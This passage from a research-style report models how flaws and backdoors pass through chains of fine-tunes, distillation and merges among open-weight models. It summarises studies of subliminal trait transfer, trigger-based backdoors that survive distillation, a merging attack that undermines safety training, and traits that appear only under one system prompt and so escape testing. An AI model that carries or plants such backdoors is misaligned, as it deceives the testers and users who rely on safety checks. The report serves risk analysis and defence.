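A merge can also have a flaw that none of its parents showed. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that hides components in models so that merging the models undermines their safety training. Under all three rules, such a merge would count as clean if every parent had passed its own safety tests.

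## Does a flaw fade as it passes down several generations?

In the longest controlled experiments, flaws mostly fade or hold steady from one generation to the next, and only some kinds of training make them stronger. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models trained on other models' outputs, and there is much less evidence on long chains of ordinary fine-tunes.

### Why survival may not multiply

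If each step keeps a flaw with probability s, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, the flaw survives k steps with probability s^k. With s = 0.5, it reaches half of the children, a quarter of the grandchildren, and about one in a thousand models ten steps down.

That calculation fails if some flaws are more durable than others. A backdoor in weights that fine-tuning barely changes will probably survive the next fine-tune for the same reason it survived the last. Suppose half of all flaws survive each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average survival probability is still 0.5 for one step, but for k steps it is ½(0.9^k) + ½(0.1^k).

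| Steps | Independent, s = 0.5 | Mixture of durable and fragile flaws | Share of the mixture's remaining flaws that survive this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 82% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 89% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% | 90% |

The first step removes most of the fragile flaws, so 90% of those that remain are durable, although no individual flaw has become more durable. Any lasting difference between flaws has this effect, because the average of s^k is never lower than the average of s, raised to the power k. If the difference is instead between fine-tuning jobs, with one developer training heavily and the next lightly, and the two choices are unrelated, the simple formula still holds with the average s.

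Gradual weakening has the opposite effect. If every fine-tune cuts a backdoor's attack success rate to 80% of its previous value, the rate falls from 100% to 80%, 64%, 51% and then 41%. If the backdoor counts as surviving while its rate is at least 50%, it always survives three fine-tunes and fails at the fourth. Someone who measured only the first fine-tune would estimate s as 1 and expect the backdoor to survive indefinitely.

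### Subliminal learning

The most detailed experiment on chains builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers, which is a form of distillation. The student sometimes picks up the obsession even though the numbers never mention cats.

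Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. They also proved that if the teacher and student start from identical weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher's goal. This helps explain why the effect appeared when the models shared a base.

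Later work mostly supports this condition, though it shows that a shared base helps a great deal rather than being strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer, usually much weaker, between small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Among students that beat every control model, the median rise in the probability of naming the target animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 points when their architectures differed. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, rather than from finished text, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

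The effect also depends on the training method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is usually absent with full fine-tuning and strong with adapters, although Tang and colleagues did produce it with full fine-tuning.

Backdoors can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on the teachers' number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. When a prompt contained the trigger, the teachers answered in French 95.5% of the time and the students 23.5% of the time on average. The students never did so without the trigger. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on only the numbers needed 50 times as much data, and the rate at which it answered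 the trigger in French peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%.

### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended subliminal learning from one step to ten. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 short examples for each. Each copy then produced 30,000 continuations of random number sequences, and a filter discarded any that contained letters. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the rest, had that student produce numbers for the next one, and repeated the process until each chain had ten generations of students.

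The researchers tested every generation with 20 questions that asked for a choice of animal, and counted how often the answers mentioned owls. They also measured how far each model's internal activations had shifted from those of the original Qwen model in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. The table combines the results from the three chains.

| Measurement | Teachers | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
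|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions owls, with Qwen's default system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Mentions owls, with an empty system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Internal shift, as a share of the teacher's | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |

The original Qwen model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers, so the 21.1% rate at generation ten is a clear remnant of the trait. Nearly half of the behaviour disappeared at the first step. After that, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. The decay also slowed, from 86% kept per step in generations one to five to 93% in generations five to ten. If every step had lost as large a share as the first, only 0.3% of answers would have mentioned owls by generation ten. But the first step differed from the rest because the teachers had learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers.

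The slowdown resembles the mixture example, but three chains are not enough to establish the cause. The trait may also be settling at a permanent level. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the data slightly better than one that declines steadily to zero, but Vo and colleagues conclude that ten generations are too few to tell which is right.

The evidence of a mixture is clearer at the start of the chains. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers in the same way except for the random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every test answer. The filter passed 61% to 97% of the number sequences from six of them, but only about 2% from the other two. One of those two left 444 usable sequences, and its student showed no clear sign of the trait. The researchers chose two of their three main chains because the teachers' outputs passed the filter so often. The 90% figure therefore describes chains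 in which the first step had already worked, and a randomly chosen teacher could easily start a chain that fails at once.

The 90% figure is the share of the trait's rate that remains from one generation to the next, not the probability that a chain keeps the trait. If the trait counts as lost once its rate falls below 5%, all three chains still carried it at generation ten. If the rate kept falling by a tenth of its value per generation, it would drop below 5% about fourteen generations later, at roughly the same time in all three chains.

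### Carried but not expressed

When Vo and colleagues replaced Qwen's default system prompt with an empty one, the generation-ten students never mentioned owls, yet their internal activations were still shifted towards the teachers' on every question. To test whether this shift could produce the behaviour, they took the difference between a generation-ten student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model's activations as it ran. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers with the empty prompt. When they did the same using a student from a chain that never had the trait, the original model never mentioned owls.

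The preference for owls almost disappeared because the default prompt was left out, not because the chain was long, since even the first generation rarely showed it without that prompt. Every student was trained with the default prompt, so the preference probably became tied to it, much as a backdoor is tied to its trigger. A tester who left out the default prompt would have judged all of these models clean, while people who used them normally would have seen owls in a fifth of answers.

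Nobody has tested whether a model that never expresses a trait can still pass it on. If it can, a flaw could seem to skip a generation, and anyone estimating s from behaviour alone would count some carriers as clean. The internal measurement is little help in practice because it requires the original teachers and a known trait.

### When a flaw grows stronger

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, also trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs, but used ordinary text that openly showed the trait. They tried seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. When each generation restarted from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 generations without growing. In a version of the experiment that trained models on free-form documents,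 traits grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the training data. One trait grew when the first model trained on 24 examples but almost vanished when that model trained on 26.

Traits grew reliably when each new model inherited its predecessor's weights and the training rewarded it for preferring its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when each model had the same kind of training but started fresh. Fine-tuning chains also carry over the weights, but ordinary fine-tuning data don't usually reward the flaw.

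Distillation can also strengthen a backdoor in a single step. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The backdoored teachers refused to answer when an image contained a faint texture. The paper tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

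Across six pairs of teacher and student models, the attack success rate was zero when few of the training images contained the trigger. Raising that share by another five percentage points or less increased the success rate to between 85% and nearly 100%. When a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model taught a 7-billion-parameter one, the success rate was zero with the trigger in 10% of images and 99.4% with it in 12.5%. Conventional distillation, in which the student copies the teacher's answers, passed the backdoor on more gradually.

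The jump follows from how the student learns. If p is the student's current probability of refusing, the push towards refusal is proportional to p(1 − p). Other things being equal, a student that refuses once in a thousand times gets a push about 250 times weaker than one that refuses half the time. The refusal rate therefore barely changes for a long while, then rises faster as the student's own refusals give the teacher more chances to reinforce them. Removing every refusal from the training text did not prevent the jump, and attack success ended between 78% and 99.7%.

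Those tests required adding triggered images to the student's training data. Fu and colleagues also built a teacher that was meant to answer normally while giving refusals a hidden probability of up to about 20% when the trigger was present. They distilled it using only ordinary public images, and the student refused 73% of the time when the trigger was present, far more often than the teacher was meant to.

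The paper's main text lists transfer between model families as unexplored, but its appendix reports one such test, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to InternVL2.5-4B. Attack success again stayed low at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. The two families overlap, because InternVL2.5-4B is built around a Qwen2.5 language model. The two models share almost their entire vocabulary, so the researchers could compare their probabilities word by word. The result shows that a backdoor can pass between models with different image-processing designs, but it is weaker evidence that one can pass between unrelated language models.

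### Links that the recorded graph lacks

Lineage records usually leave out distillation and generated training data. Many developers do not even name the data they used. In a sample of popular text-generation models, Chen and colleagues found that 77% of those that should have cited a training dataset did not.

These missing links could matter most inside the large star-shaped clusters. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent share a base, which is the condition under which subliminal learning works best. If one developer trains on text that the other's model wrote, a flaw could pass from one model to the other, even though the recorded graph shows no route for it. A flaw could therefore spread even from a model with no recorded children.

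How well such a link carries a trait depends on its direction. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model were better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one, while others were better at acquiring one. A model in the middle of a chain has to acquire a trait and then pass it on, so using a single s for every link is a rough approximation.

Chains are also the only structure that the multi-generation experiments have covered. A real training set may contain text from many models, some with a flaw and some without. Vo and colleagues point out that mixing could dilute, interfere with or reinforce a trait, and that nobody has tested which.

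### What may be assumed of fine-tuning chains

The 90% figure from Vo and colleagues' chains cannot be applied to fine-tuning chains. Each student in their chains started without the trait and had to learn it, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's flaw and may lose it.

The closest evidence for fine-tuning comes from training one model repeatedly. Zhan and colleagues put a backdoored 7-billion-weight model through three rounds of clean training. The backdoor kept 20% of its success rate after the first round, 85% of what remained after the second, and 12% of what remained after the third. The decay rate was not constant, and it did not steadily slow down.

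For published models, Chen and colleagues followed six chains from the most popular clusters and found that, in most cases, the changes in hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection they had seen over one step also held over several. Six chains is a very small sample, and a repeated pattern doesn't show that a flaw has the same probability of surviving each step. If each full fine-tune raised a model's prompt-injection rate by 22 percentage points, the typical one-step increase, three in a row would raise it from 20% to 86%.

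Until someone tests longer chains, a range is safer than a single estimate. The fine-tuning experiments gave an average s of about 0.3 for ordinary backdoors at the 50% cut-off. If the steps were independent, 9% of backdoors would survive two fine-tunes and 2.7% would survive three. If every backdoor either always survived or never did, 30% would survive in both cases. The all-or-nothing results of most individual studies favour the 30% figure, but gradual weakening could push survival below even the estimates that assume independence. In the recorded graph, this uncertainty affects only the fifth or so of fine-tuned models that are two or more fine-tunes from the top of their family.

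## How many descendants does a flaw reach when each model has one parent?

When each model has one parent, a flaw's reach depends mainly on where it begins. A flaw in the first model of a large family can spread to much of it, while one in a randomly chosen model reaches only a few others on average, whatever the shape of the family. Mathematicians have proved how fast reach grows in several kinds of random tree. The numerical examples and the comparisons with Hugging Face are original calculations unless the text names a source.

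### Stars, chains and branching trees

In a tree, only one path leads from the root to any other model. If each step independently passes on a flaw with probability s, a model d steps below a flawed root has the flaw with probability s^d. The expected share of flawed models is therefore the average of s^d over the whole tree. Bertoin (2012) uses this identity in *Almost giant clusters for percolation on large trees with logarithmic heights* to study much larger trees.

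The table applies this to three families of about a thousand models. The binary tree has nine generations below the root, and every model above the last generation has two children. Each number is the expected count of flawed descendants, excluding the model where the flaw began.

| Shape | Descendants of the root | Flaw in the root, s = 0.9 | Flaw in the root, s = 0.5 | Flaw in a random model, s = 0.9 |
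|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 999 | 899 | 500 | 0.9 |
| Binary tree | 1,022 | 444 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Chain | 999 | 9 | 1 | 8.9 |

Suppose each child keeps its parent's flaw with probability s = 0.9. In a star, where every descendant is a direct child of the flawed model, 90% of descendants inherit the flaw on average. In a chain, where each model has one child, the expected number of flawed descendants is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which stays below 9 however long the chain is. In a binary tree, generation k has 2^k models, each flawed with probability 0.9^k, so it has 1.8^k flawed models on average. If s is 0.5 instead, the tree averages one flawed model per generation, or nine over nine generations.

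The order reverses in the last column because a randomly chosen model in a star almost certainly has no children, while one in a chain usually has many descendants.

A flaw that begins in a randomly chosen model reaches fewer than s/(1−s) descendants on average, whatever the shape of the graph. This limit is 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.9. A model can receive a flaw from its parent with probability s, from its grandparent with probability s², and so on, and these probabilities add up to less than s/(1−s) over all its ancestors. Each ancestor-descendant pair adds the same probability to the ancestor's total as to the descendant's, so the average number of descendants a flaw reaches has the same limit. The shape of the graph can still concentrate the damage in a few starting points.

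### When new models choose parents at random

Real model families grow one model at a time. In the simplest description, each new model is equally likely to have any existing model as its parent. Mathematicians call the result a random recursive tree.

Suppose the root is flawed and F of the first n models carry the flaw. The next model chooses a flawed parent with probability F/n and keeps the flaw with probability s, so F rises by sF/n on average. In other words, when the family grows by 1%, its flawed part grows by about s%. Starting from one flawed model, the expected reach is

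E[F] = (1 + s/1)(1 + s/2) … (1 + s/(n−1)) ≈ n^s / Γ(1+s).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The factor 1/Γ(1+s) is always between 1 and 1.13, so n^s alone is a good approximation. In *Broadcasting induced colourings of random recursive trees and preferential attachment trees*, Desmarais, Holmgren and Wagner (2021) state the same growth rate and constant, which they credit to earlier work.

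Individual outcomes vary widely around this average. Desmarais and colleagues describe the limiting distribution of reach divided by n^s, which at s = 0.5 is the positive half of a bell curve. In a family of a million models, the expected reach is about 1,130, but there is a 10% chance of a reach below 180 and a 10% chance of one above 2,300. The first few derivations cause most of this variation, because an early child that loses the flaw may have a large share of the later descendants.

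### When popular models attract more children

Under preferential attachment as defined here, a model's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to its number of children plus one, so a model with nine children is ten times as likely to be chosen as a model with none.

A family of n models has a total weight of 2n − 1, because each model contributes one and each model except the root adds one to its parent. Let W be the combined weight of the flawed models. A new model chooses a flawed parent with probability W/(2n−1), and two things can then add to W:

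- The parent gains a child, so its weight rises by one even if the child is clean.
- The child keeps the flaw with probability s, and if it does, it adds its own weight of one.

W therefore rises on average by (1+s)W/(2n−1), or about (1+s)/2 times W/n. By the same reasoning as before, W grows like n^((1+s)/2). The number of flawed models grows at the same rate because it settles at about s/(1+s) of W.

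The result differs from uniform choice because clean children, though they do not carry the flaw, make their flawed parent more popular, so it gets more children that might carry it. *On a class of random walks with reinforced memory* (2019) contrasts this process with one in which a link adds to the parent's weight only if it is unbroken. The same calculation then gives an exponent of 2s/(1+s). At s = 0.5, a flaw in the root of a million-model family would reach roughly 10,000 models instead of 31,600.

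Desmarais and colleagues prove that the exponent is (1+s)/2 and give the average constant as 2√π / ((1+s)Γ(s/2)). The table shows the expected reach of a flaw in the root of a family of 1,000,000 models, first from the exponent alone and then with the constant. The rows for s = 0.3 and s = 0.8 roughly match the averages for ordinary and persistent backdoors after one fine-tune.

| s | Uniform, exponent only | Uniform, with constant | Preferential, exponent only | Preferential, with constant |
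|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63 | 70 | 7,900 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,130 | 31,600 | 20,600 |
| 0.8 | 63,100 | 67,700 | 251,000 | 223,000 |
| 0.9 | 251,000 | 261,000 | 501,000 | 475,000 |

Preferential attachment matters most when s, the chance that a flaw passes from parent to child, is low. Such a flaw rarely survives several steps, so it reaches many models only if a flawed model has many direct children. In a family of a million models, the root has about 14 children on average under uniform choice and about 1,770 under preferential attachment. If the root is flawed and s = 0.5, about seven children inherit the flaw in the first case and nearly 900 in the second. When s is high, a flaw can spread down long lines of descent, so its reach depends less on models with many children.

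### When a constant share of the family stays flawed

For any fixed s below 1, the flawed share of a family shrinks as the family grows, though sometimes very slowly. If each new model's parent is chosen uniformly at random and s = 0.9, a flaw in the root reaches 26% of a family of a million models and 13% of a family of a billion.

The flawed share can stay constant only if s moves closer to 1 as the family grows. Suppose s = 1 − a/ln n, where a is fixed and ln n is the natural logarithm of the number of models. Then n^s equals n·e^(−a), so the flawed share is e^(−a). For preferential attachment, the exponent is (1+s)/2, so the share is e^(−a/2).

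Both agree with published theorems. Bertoin gives e^(−a) for uniform choice. In *Supercritical Percolation on Large Scale-Free Random Trees*, Bertoin and Uribe Bravo (2018) prove a more general result for preferential attachment, which gives e^(−a/2) when a model's weight is its number of links, counting its children and, except for the root, its parent.

In a family of a million models, ln n is about 13.8, so a = 1 gives s ≈ 0.928. If 7% of children lose a flaw at each step, it would remain in 37% of the family under uniform choice and 61% under preferential attachment.

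The logarithm appears because the typical depth of these trees is about ln n steps under uniform choice and half that under preferential attachment. Bertoin's criterion also applies to other trees. A constant share of models stays flawed when the chance of losing the flaw at each step is comparable to one divided by the typical depth. In a family whose typical depth does not increase as the family grows, such as a star, a constant share stays flawed for any fixed s above zero.

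*Percolation on random recursive trees* (Baur, 2018) covers smaller and larger values of 1 − s when parents are chosen uniformly at random. If 1 − s is much smaller than 1/ln n, nearly the whole family stays flawed. If 1 − s is much larger than 1/ln n but still tends to zero, the flawed share tends to zero, although the number of flawed models still grows like n^s.

### Can the first flaw remain the most widespread?

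Suppose every model that does not inherit its parent's flaw introduces a different flaw of its own, which spreads with the same s. The family then divides into groups of models that share a flaw, which are the clusters of percolation theory.

Most of the groups are tiny. *Size distribution of clusters in site-percolation on random recursive tree* (Gu and Yuan, 2026) studies a close variant in which each new model chooses its parent uniformly at random, and models rather than links are removed at random. The number of groups of size k falls roughly in proportion to k^(−1−1/s), or k^(−3) at s = 0.5. Yet the largest groups have sizes of order n^s, the same order as the root's group, so a flaw that first appears in a later model can spread on a similar scale to one in the root. When s is close to 1, Baur finds that the next largest groups are only about 1 − s times the size of the root's.

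In June, Zheng (2026) proved in *Can the root cluster remain largest forever in random recursive tree percolation?* that, when parents are chosen uniformly and s is fixed above zero, the root's group has a positive probability of remaining the largest, or tied for largest, throughout the family's growth. This probability rises with s and tends to zero as s does.

The proof compares the size of the root's group with that of each new rival group. A rival starts with one model, and if the root's group already has L models, the rival's chance of ever overtaking it is at most e^(−cL) for some positive constant c. The root's group normally keeps growing, so these chances shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, even though the number of rivals is unlimited. Zheng also shows that if the root's group stays ahead of one rival, it is more likely to stay ahead of others, so the separate estimates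 can be combined.

The root's flaw has an advantage from being first, but an argument in the same paper limits its chance of ending up ahead to (1+s)/2, which is 75% at s = 0.5. With probability 1 − s, the second model doesn't inherit the root's flaw. The root's flaw and the second model's own flaw then start level, so the root's flaw has at most an even chance of ending up ahead.

### Why the age of the flawed model matters

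An early model has had more time to gain descendants. Under uniform choice, the i-th model in a family of n has about n/i descendants on average, counting itself. These descendants form a random tree of the same kind, so a flaw that begins in the i-th model reaches roughly (n/i)^s of them. *On a class of random walks with reinforced memory* proves a bound of this form for both uniform choice and preferential attachment, with (1+s)/2 replacing s under preferential attachment.

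The table gives the expected reach in a family of a million models, including the model where the flaw began.

| Where the flaw begins | Uniform, s = 0.5 | Preferential, s = 0.5 | Uniform, s = 0.9 | Preferential, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st model | 1,130 | 20,600 | 261,000 | 475,000 |
| 100th model | 100 | 330 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000th model | 10 | 11 | 63 | 38 |
| 500,000th model | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

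Preferential attachment makes flaws in the earliest models spread much further, but it can reduce the spread of flaws in later models, because new models are reused less often than established hubs. Averaged over all starting points, expected reach approaches 1/(1−s) in both kinds of tree, which is 2 at s = 0.5 and 10 at s = 0.9.

Even those averages are higher than the typical result. Desmarais and colleagues' formulas imply that in a large tree, half of the models have no children under uniform choice, and two-thirds have none under preferential attachment. Some of the others have children, but none that inherit the flaw. At s = 0.5, a flaw in a randomly chosen model reaches no other model 67% of the time under uniform choice and 77% under preferential attachment.

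On Hugging Face the figure is even higher, because only about 4.5% of derived models have children. In Laufer and colleagues' fine-tuning graph, a flaw that begins in a random model has on average at most about 0.6 flawed descendants at s = 0.5, and at most 1.5 at s = 0.9. These limits follow from the shares of models in the graph that have a grandparent or great-grandparent. Flaws in a few hubs account for much of this average.

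The file flaws that Nguyen and colleagues studied fit this pattern, with one flagged child for every 395 flagged models. Even if scanners had flagged every child, the rate would have been only one for every 41.

### Real families are more like stars

The largest families on Hugging Face are shallower than both growing trees. If each new model in the Qwen1.5-0.5B cluster of 32,554 models had chosen its parent uniformly at random, a flaw in the root would reach about 200 models at s = 0.5. With preferential attachment, it would reach about 1,600. The actual cluster is almost a perfect star, so the expected reach is about 16,200.

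A stronger form of preferential attachment comes closer. Suppose a model with k children has weight 1 + αk, so α = 0 is uniform choice and α = 1 is the version used so far. Desmarais and colleagues' results then give a childless share of (1+α)/(2+α) and a reach exponent of (s+α)/(1+α). For 95.5% of models to be childless, α must be about 20.

With α = 20 and s = 0.5, the exponent is 0.98, and a flaw in the root of a million-model family reaches about 364,000 models, compared with a maximum of 500,000 for a perfect star. The same α implies that the number of children per model follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.05, fairly close to the measured 1.92. Quality or automated uploading could produce the same pattern, so the match doesn't show that each extra child makes a model that much more attractive.

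*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found similar concentration in a sample of 109,211 models connected to those that applications use. In that sample, 90.1% of the models descended from 161 roots, an average of about 611 models per root. Because the sample began with models in use, it probably overrepresents popular families compared with the whole site.

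### Quality and ageing

Ordinary preferential attachment also assumes that a model never goes out of fashion. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, instead adapted a formula for how scientific papers gather citations. The number of models fine-tuned from a given parent by t months after its release is

c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1.

Here λ measures the parent's overall attractiveness, μ sets how soon it becomes popular, and σ sets how long its popularity lasts. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1.

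Differentiating the formula shows that a parent with c children gains new ones at a rate proportional to c + 1, the same weight as before, multiplied by its quality λ and a factor that depends on its age. But the total levels off at e^λ − 1, so a flaw in a parent with λ = 7 would reach about 1,100 direct children, however large the site became.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models reasonably well but fails for some with sudden jumps in popularity. For those, the fitted values of λ can reach 10⁵ or 10⁷, which would imply an impossible number of children. The paper does not compare the formula with rival explanations, so a good fit is only weak evidence that models gain children because they are already popular. In the data, 52 of the 4,121 parents account for 80% of the fine-tuned models.

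A flaw can stop spreading if models age, meaning that they become less likely to be chosen as parents as they gain children. Desmarais and colleagues analyse trees in which models age this way and none can have more than d children. If s, the probability that a child inherits its parent's flaw, is at most 1/d, a flaw in the root eventually stops spreading. Above that threshold it may still die out early, but the expected number of models it reaches grows like n^((sd−1)/(d−1)), where n is the number of models in the tree. With a limit of ten children and s = 0.5, the exponent is 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 when parents are chosen uniformly at random. Without a limit, any s above zero lets the flaw keep spreading as long as the tree grows.

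*The existence of a giant cluster for percolation on large Crump-Mode-Jagers trees* (Berzunza, 2019) lets a model's rate of having children depend on its age in much more general ways. The reach exponent is the growth rate of the flawed part of the family divided by the growth rate of the whole. The theorem applies when s tends to 1, and it assumes that all models reproduce according to the same random pattern. It therefore doesn't cover a site where one company's new release can draw developers away from every older family at once.

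### When s is not the same for every link

If s varies randomly from link to link and is unrelated to which models later get children, the growth formulas still hold with the average s. On Hugging Face the two are probably related, because people usually run quantised copies rather than build on them.

Suppose that 60% of new models are adapters or quantised copies that always keep their parent's flaw, and 40% are full fine-tunes that keep it with probability 0.3. The average s is then 0.72, which gives an expected reach of about 23,000 in a family of a million under uniform choice. If nobody builds on the adapters or copies, the flaw can spread further only through the fine-tunes. The expected reach then falls to about 300, so the links that best preserve a flaw may contribute little to its further spread.

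Differences between flaws, by contrast, raise the expected reach. In the earlier mixture, half the flaws are durable (s = 0.9) and half are fragile (s = 0.1). Under uniform choice, the expected reach of a root's flaw is then about 131,000 models out of a million, almost all of it from the durable half. If every flaw had s = 0.5, the expected reach would be 1,130. If real backdoors are similarly mixed, putting the average measured s into the growth formula could underestimate expected reach a hundredfold.

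## When do merges let a flaw persist across the whole population?

If one flawed parent is enough to make a merged model flawed, a flaw can hold a constant share of a growing population only when s times the average number of parents per new model exceeds 1. On Hugging Face, that average is barely above one even among derived models, so very few flaws would meet this condition. Merging is much more common in some families of language models, where a very persistent flaw might last. If a merged model inherits a flaw only when most of its parents carry it, a rare flaw dies out however common merging is. Figures without a named source are original calculations.

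### The merge threshold

Suppose the developer of each new model picks m parents at random from the existing models, a share x of which is flawed. Any one parent is flawed and passes the flaw on with probability sx. The new model is clean only if none of the m parents does so, which makes the probability that it is flawed

f(x) = 1 − (1 − sx)^m.

When f(x) is greater than x, new models are flawed more often than existing ones, so the share of flawed models rises. For small x, f(x) is approximately msx, so a rare flaw becomes more common if ms is above 1 and less common if ms is below 1. If the number of parents varies from model to model, the same condition holds with the mean number of parents in place of m.

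For a population where every new model is a merge, the table shows the share of models that carry a flaw once that share stops changing. When each merge has two parents, this share is x = (2s − 1)/s².

| s | Two parents each | Three parents each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | dies out | dies out |
| 0.4 | dies out | 44% |
| 0.5 | dies out (critical value) | 76% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 99.9% |

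At the critical value, the flaw's share of the population declines very slowly. With two parents and s = 0.5, a flaw in 10% of models when the population is 1,000 would still be in about 8.5% when it reaches a million.

A theorem in *Coexistence in preferential attachment networks* supports this calculation. Antunović, Mossel and Rácz (2013) consider a growing network in which each new node links to m existing nodes and takes one of two types. A new node with k links to nodes of the first type takes that type with probability p_k. They prove that the share of each type converges, and that unless p_k = k/m for every k, it can converge only to certain solutions of a polynomial equation. Setting p_k = 1 − (1 − s)^k turns that equation into f(x) = x.

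Their theorem also rules out convergence to zero above the threshold, so a flaw that starts in a single model always eventually reaches the level in the table, provided nobody deletes models. This result and the merge threshold are the same whether developers choose parents uniformly or favour popular ones, although in a tree that choice greatly affects how fast a flaw spreads.

A flaw can take a very long time to spread. Suppose one model in a population of 1,000 is flawed, every new model has two parents, and developers choose parents uniformly. Ignoring chance variation, at s = 0.9 the flaw reaches half its final level when the population has grown about 5,500-fold, to 5.5 million models. At s = 0.6, the population would have to grow about 50 trillion-fold. A flaw with s only slightly above the threshold would therefore remain rare on any real site.

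### Hugging Face is close to a tree

Merges make up 2.4% of the derived models that Chen and colleagues counted, but their census does not give the average number of parents per merge. That average can't be calculated from the totals either, because the census reports 540,838 as both the number of derived models and the number of derivations, which would mean one parent per model. The merges they tested for inherited weaknesses had two or three parents. If every merge had two, the average derived model would have 1.024 parents, and s would have to exceed about 0.98 for a flaw to persist. If every merge had three, the average would be 1.047 and the threshold about 0.95.

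Those values are far above the rough average of 0.3 for ordinary backdoors after one fine-tune, and above the 0.8 for backdoors designed to persist. Adapters and quantised copies may preserve a flaw more reliably, but people seldom build on them.

New models trained from scratch make it harder for a flaw to persist, because they have no parent to inherit it from. If they make up a share r of new models and the rest have μ parents on average, the condition for persistence becomes s(1 − r)μ > 1. Suppose a fifth of new models start from scratch and the others have two parents each. At s = 0.9, the flaw then settles at 68% instead of 99%. At s = 0.6, it dies out instead of settling at 56%.

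In an average week of Chen and colleagues' data, developers added 7,624 connected models, of which 192 were not derived from anything and 222 were merges. Counting the 192 as having no parents lowers the average number of parents per model to between 1.00 and 1.03, depending on whether merges have two or three parents, so s would have to be at least 0.97.

Another 19,687 new models a week had no recorded relatives. Including them lowers the average to 0.28 or 0.29 parents per new model, so no flaw could hold a constant share of the whole site, even with s = 1. Missing records are unlikely to change this. Chen and colleagues estimated that about a third of derived models have no declared parent, at least among popular text generators, and correcting for that raises the average to only about 0.4.

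Merges could matter more than their number suggests. A model without children cannot spread a flaw, so the threshold depends on the average number of parents among models that people later build on. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that merged language models are often more popular than their parents. If two-parent merges made up 20% of the models that people build on, the threshold would fall to 0.83. The censuses do not report the actual share.

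### Families that merge more

Language-model developers do most of the merging. Chen and colleagues found that, among merged models with a labelled task, 94% were for language and 5% for images. Merging is also more common in some language-model families than in others. The table uses their merge shares and assumes that all of a merge's parents belong to the same family.

| Group | Merges as a share of derivations | s needed with two parents per merge | s needed with three parents per merge |
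|---|---|---|---|
| All derived models | 2.4% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 18.5% | 0.84 | 0.73 |

A backdoor with s = 0.8 could therefore persist in the Mistral family if merges there have three parents on average, but not if they have two.

The family percentages are uncertain, because Chen and colleagues may have counted something other than all the models in a cluster. Their three percentages for Qwen1.5-0.5B match 56 fine-tunes, 2 merges and 49 quantised models out of 107, but the cluster has 32,554 models. The Mistral figure is more reliable, because Rahman and colleagues' data give almost the same share, 19%.

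Rahman and colleagues count a much higher share of merges in some other families, up to 62% of the descendants of Llama-3.1-70B. Their categories overlap, so some of these models may be, for example, quantised copies of merges. But even if every overlap involved a merge and we counted none of those models as merges, merges would still make up 25% of the family. With two parents per merge, that puts the threshold at 0.80 or lower.

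Models in Stalnaker and colleagues' largest component had an average of 1.23 parents, which gives another estimate of the threshold, 0.81. The component is not typical of the site, since components become large partly because merges join them.

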